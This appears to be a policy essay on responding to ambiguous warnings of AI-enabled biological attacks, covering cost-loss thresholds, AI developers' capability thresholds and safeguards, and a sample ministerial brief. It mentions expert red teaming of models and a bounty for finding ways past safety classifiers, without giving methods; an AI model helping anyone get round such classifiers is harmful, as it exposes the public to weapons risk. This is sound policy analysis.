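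Some of these actions take very little effort. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, by the defence researcher Regan Copple (2024), describes how radar operators on Oahu saw aircraft approaching about an hour before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and telephoned the lieutenant on duty. He assumed they were American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them, without radioing the aircraft to check. A standing order to challenge unidentified aircraft would have taken almost no effort, and if the aircraft had not replied, he would have had a reason to alert the gun crews.

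### Plans that wait for certainty

Copple objects to military plans that depend on "unambiguous warning", meaning evidence so clear that nobody could doubt a war was coming. She once watched American officers try to define the term for more than 90 minutes, and they ended up disagreeing more strongly than when they had started. If a plan tells commanders to act on unambiguous warning, each can reasonably think the moment has not arrived.

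Before the 1973 war, Israeli planners assumed that they would have 48 hours of clear warning, enough time to call up the reserves and move them to the border. From the late 1960s, Egypt's army held an exercise near the Suez Canal every year so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops there. Shortly before the attack, Egypt mobilised reservists for the exercise and then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Egypt could not hide its army, but it supplied enough innocent explanations to keep the Israelis unsure. Israel began a partial call-up on the morning of the attack, at least two days later than its plans required.

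Copple wants planners to expect warnings to be ambiguous and to act on an adversary's posture and readiness for war. Her account of the problem is persuasive, but she says little about the disruption false alarms cause. If Israel had called up all its reserves for every Egyptian exercise, it would have taken much of the workforce away from their jobs each year. It needed a partial response to each exercise, such as cancelling leave and moving some regular units forward.

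### Graduated response

A graduated response is a series of steps that officials agree in advance. They take the cheap and reversible steps when the probability of a threat is low, and keep the costly or permanent ones for when it is higher. This order follows the cost-loss rule, which says a step is worth taking once the probability of the threat exceeds the step's cost divided by the loss it would avoid.

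Each step needs a trigger, which is an observable event after which officials should act. "A trial in which AI at least doubles novices' success in a laboratory" is a much better trigger than "serious concern about AI", which officials would argue about as Copple's officers did. The event should also be strong enough evidence to lift the probability over the step's threshold. Otherwise the trigger will commit officials to spending that their own estimate does not justify.

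Each step also needs an owner, a named person with the authority and money to carry it out. If three departments share the job, each can wait for the other two to act. Finally, each step needs a review date, when the owner must renew, change or drop it. Without one, a temporary step can last for years because nobody wants to be blamed for cancelling it just before an attack.

A low-regret measure is cheap or useful enough to be worth taking even if the threat proves unreal. Suppose a measure costs C, brings a benefit B whether or not anyone attacks, and would avoid a loss L in an attack. It is worthwhile when the probability q satisfies

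q > (C − B) / L

For example, a system for reporting unusual illnesses might cost 10 units a year, save 8 by catching ordinary outbreaks, and avoid a loss of 100 in an attack. Its threshold is 2%, or 10% if officials ignore the savings from ordinary outbreaks. If catching ordinary outbreaks saved 10 units or more a year, the system would be worth having even if nobody ever attacked. Supporters of almost any programme can claim side benefits, so officials should examine B as carefully as the probability.

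Reversible steps deserve some preference because officials can end them when the evidence changes. An AI company that tightens a filter, for example, can loosen it again in a day. Sometimes, though, carrying on as normal is the irreversible choice. A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but if it delays the release, it can still decide later whether to go ahead.

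A graduated response can fail if the later steps take too long. A government that waits for strong evidence before it starts building a vaccine factory may not have it until after the outbreak. It can reduce the delay by paying early for the slow but inexpensive parts, such as designs and permits. The response can also fail if an adversary learns the triggers. He can then stay just below them or, as Egypt did with its exercises, set off alarms until the defenders stop responding.

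This approach partly resolves what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Review dates make bad measures easier to remove, and cheap early steps leave people less exposed. But the dilemma remains for any measure that is expensive, slow and hard to undo.

### Capability thresholds in practice

AI developers have already tried to agree on some responses in advance. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models improved. The frameworks often call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a specified capability threshold. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

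Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 even though the model scored slightly below the threshold in the company's planning trial. The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. The company also tightened security against theft of the model and offered outside researchers up to $45,000 for finding a general way past the classifiers.

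In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that even a modest increase in the risk of a biological attack deserved high priority, because the harm could be enormous, defences are hard to build and there might be no early signs of an attack. This is the cost-loss argument without the numbers. It is a good argument for filters, because they are fairly cheap and easy to change, but it would need more support to justify stopping AI development.

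OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which its policy called for stronger safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies still released their products, so this was a middle step rather than the most cautious one.

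After Opus 4, Anthropic required the stronger safeguards for any model of similar or greater general ability, as measured by automated tests. It reserved its expensive trials with human participants for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. This policy puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer protections, but it also leaves outsiders with less evidence. The company did not repeat the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. A company that has already decided to act has less reason to find out how large the danger is, but a government deciding whether to buy vaccines still needs to know.

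Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's later evaluations, describes a shift in emphasis from yes-or-no thresholds to overall assessments of risk. The company now expects to publish a report on all its models and safeguards every three to six months. Such reports can express more uncertainty than a yes-or-no answer, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a company has broken a promise to use its overall judgement.

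The new policy also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. It also shows the limits of a response that a company agrees only with itself, since the company has the most reason to cancel the step that would hurt its business most.

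### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, defines both.

A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

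CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team could complete the whole process, from design to use, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to users Anthropic has vetted. The company concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

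Anthropic expressed the first conclusion with three degrees of certainty. The summary says the model "has CB-1 capabilities". A later passage says it is difficult to be fully confident, and that the company has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. The discussion of the test results says only that the model "may cross" the threshold. Anthropic would apply the same safeguards in each case, but a minister who reads only the summary could think the company has proved that the model has these capabilities.

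For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on red teaming, in which specialists deliberately seek dangerous help from a model under controlled conditions. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. The experts found that it rarely had original ideas and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that less experienced users tended to miss its errors.

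One exercise suggested the opposite. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had experts in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best non-expert team beat one expert team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the non-experts largely made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. This comes close to what CB-2 describes, although the exercise was small, concerned defence and involved no laboratory work.

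Anthropic applied extra restrictions on dual-use biology even though it had decided that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. It had done the same in June for Claude Mythos 5, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In February, its only listed measure against new weapons had been to keep monitoring what its models could do. The company therefore strengthened its response as the evidence grew, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

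### Companies that judge themselves

The company that sells Claude Mythos 5.1 also judges whether it is dangerous. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which outsiders wrote from the published evidence, agrees that the model probably has not reached CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the red teaming, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. Two of the three thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero, so a fourth opinion could have changed the overall impression considerably.

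The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human competitors had two to ten times the model's resources. Their strongest complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its decision on chemical and biological weapons, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other dangers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had also reviewed the part of the February risk report on automated research.

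Anthropic can reply that outside organisations helped to design and run several of its biological tests, but the company alone decided what the evidence meant. The need for secrecy is a better reason for caution about independent review, since a full account of the tests might help an attacker. Even so, an assessor could read the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion, as the reviewers say SecureBio has already done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

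An outside check could also establish whether a company is carrying out the response it agreed to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A safeguard the company had announced was therefore missing from part of its operations for about eleven months, though this doesn't show that any contractor sought dangerous help. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026, which counts in its favour, but an auditor might have found it sooner.

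### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold shortly before making its least certain decision about that threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist. The company set it out in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026).

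In June the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached CB-2. Somebody using the earlier wording might have decided that it had. But the earlier threshold also concerned new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and serious help to an expert team might fall short of that.

There is a reasonable case for the new definition. It specifies a particular barrier, the shortage of top specialists, so testers can compare a model with such people. "Help" for a team of experts, by contrast, could mean anything from tidying a bibliography to designing a pathogen. Developers also learn about a danger as they study it, so a threshold from two years ago may describe the wrong thing.

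But a company that can redefine a threshold when a model gets close to it has not really committed itself. Anthropic tightened its safeguards anyway, which limited the practical effect of the change. The extra safeguards are now voluntary, though, so the company could relax them without admitting that it had crossed a line. It could answer much of this objection by publishing its verdict under both the old and the new wording for the first few models after any change.

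gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* proposes intermediate warning levels, arguing that uncertain measurements bias a company towards deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold. Such levels would turn Anthropic's extra precautions from a series of separate decisions into a rule that outsiders could check. They would also create more boundaries to argue about.

### Legitimate biology that filters block

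A filter strict enough to stop a determined attacker will also stop some honest scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying snake venom. A request to isolate the toxic parts of a venom could look alarming out of context. But the company says sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research.

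Dangerous requests are rare, so most of what a filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose 10 of every million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest. For every million requests, it will block 9 dangerous ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile if most of the people affected lose only a few minutes. It would be much harder to defend if the filter kept blocking a laboratory working on a vaccine.

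Anthropic mainly responds by exempting people it has checked from its filters. In February 2026 one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them, not counting users of a separate service for the US government. Since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organisations to individual employees who need them, instead of to the whole organisation. Vetting reduces the disruption that strict filters cause to legitimate work, but a large company can get through it more easily than a student at a small university. Each exemption also creates an account that somebody might misuse or steal.

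More people will be affected if cheaper models get the same restrictions. Anthropic has already given Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as the larger Claude Opus 5. Publishing how many legitimate requests the filters block, and how long vetting takes, would help others judge whether the precaution is worth the burden on legitimate users.

### Measures for governments

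Governments can act on parts of the problem that AI companies do not control, such as laboratory materials and the spread of disease. For example, they can require companies that make DNA to screen orders by checking whether a sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so it is useful even while it remains unclear how much AI helps novices.

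*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes how DNA companies set up voluntary standards through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Because the standards are voluntary, a buyer can look for a supplier that does not follow them. Many legitimate biotechnology suppliers also lack the money to detect sophisticated attempts at misuse, and AI might make such attempts harder to spot. A government could therefore pay for better screening tools and require companies to use them.

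Disease surveillance limits the damage after an attack. Health agencies can look for unusual illnesses in hospital reports, test wastewater and compare the genomes of microbes from different patients. They would use the same system for natural outbreaks, so surveillance is a good candidate for a low-regret measure. But false alarms can make officials lose trust in such a system, as happened with BioWatch.

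Severance and colleagues report on an exercise that explored further options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, ran it with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, industry and research worked through a fictional pandemic in which an extremist group with trained scientists posed as a biotechnology start-up and used biological design tools to engineer a virus. The virus eventually killed about 60 million people. The participants then considered six ways to prevent the misuse of such tools.

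| Measure | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Let only vetted users have the most powerful tools | Most promising, if researchers everywhere can apply fairly |
| Reward safe practice, for example through research grants | Useful, especially within one country |
| Build screening into the tools | Valuable in principle, but the technology is immature |
| Agree codes of conduct | Easy to adopt, but unlikely to stop determined attackers |
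| Punish misuse with prosecutions or sanctions | Sharply divided |
| Restrict the data that developers use to train the tools | Least popular, because so much data is already public |

No participant supported a "wait and see" approach. Participants also warned that hasty measures could give a false sense of security and obstruct useful research. They preferred to act at a few critical points, such as the move from a computer design to physical materials.

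The exercise is better evidence of which measures experts prefer than of whether to act now. The organisers had told participants that the attack was real and had killed millions, so waiting was bound to look like a mistake. The group was also small, and two of its members worked for a company that makes DNA. A harder exercise would give several groups the same ambiguous early evidence, which would come from a real threat in some cases and have an innocent explanation in others. The organisers could then count how often the groups missed a real threat and how often they raised a false alarm.

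Severance and colleagues suggest one way to prepare for ambiguous evidence. Participants wanted an international forum, which could discuss what levels of AI capability should trigger immediate intervention. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on these levels before a company in a particular country had built a model that reached them.

### A model brief to a minister

The brief below uses illustrative numbers and is for a minister who has to choose between several measures. Each tier would avoid a further £10 billion of loss in an attack. Costs and probabilities both cover two years, and costs are net of the tier's benefits against natural outbreaks and attacks made without AI. Tiers that cost £10 million, £100 million and £1 billion therefore have decision thresholds of 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

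> **To the health minister, October 2026.** There is a remote chance, which we put at 0.2–2%, that by October 2028 somebody will use AI to carry out a biological attack that would otherwise have failed, killing at least 1,000 people in this country. Our confidence is low because the largest laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025 and we do not know how many groups are trying to make such a weapon. We are concerned because the best models outscore virologists on written tests, and some developers cannot rule out that their models would give serious help to people with basic scientific training. Anyone can download some capable models, which their developers can no longer monitor. There is also evidence against a large risk. In the trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. Most small groups that tried to make biological weapons failed,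 and we know of no attack in which AI was decisive. We would raise the estimate if a large trial found that current models at least double novices' success in the laboratory, or if the security service found a group with scientific staff that was trying to make a weapon. We would lower it if such a trial found little or no difference. Another high score on a written test would barely change it. We ask you to approve tier 1 now, because it is worthwhile anywhere in our range. Tier 2 is worthwhile only in the upper part of the range, so we ask for £2 million for a trial of current models, which will report by March 2027, and for your decision on tier 2 the following month. We do not recommend tier 3 at present.

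| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Require screening of DNA orders and speed up hospital reports of unusual illness | Reserve vaccine production capacity and store tests and protective equipment | Buy vaccines and treatments for the whole population |
| Net cost | £10 million | £100 million | £1 billion |
| Decision threshold | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Trigger | None, start now | The trial finds at least a doubling, or the security service finds a group | Both of the tier 2 triggers occur, and a new estimate exceeds 10% |
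| Owner | Director of health security | Chief medical officer | Health minister, with the finance ministry |
| Review date | October 2027 | April 2027, then every six months | Within a week of the triggers, then monthly |
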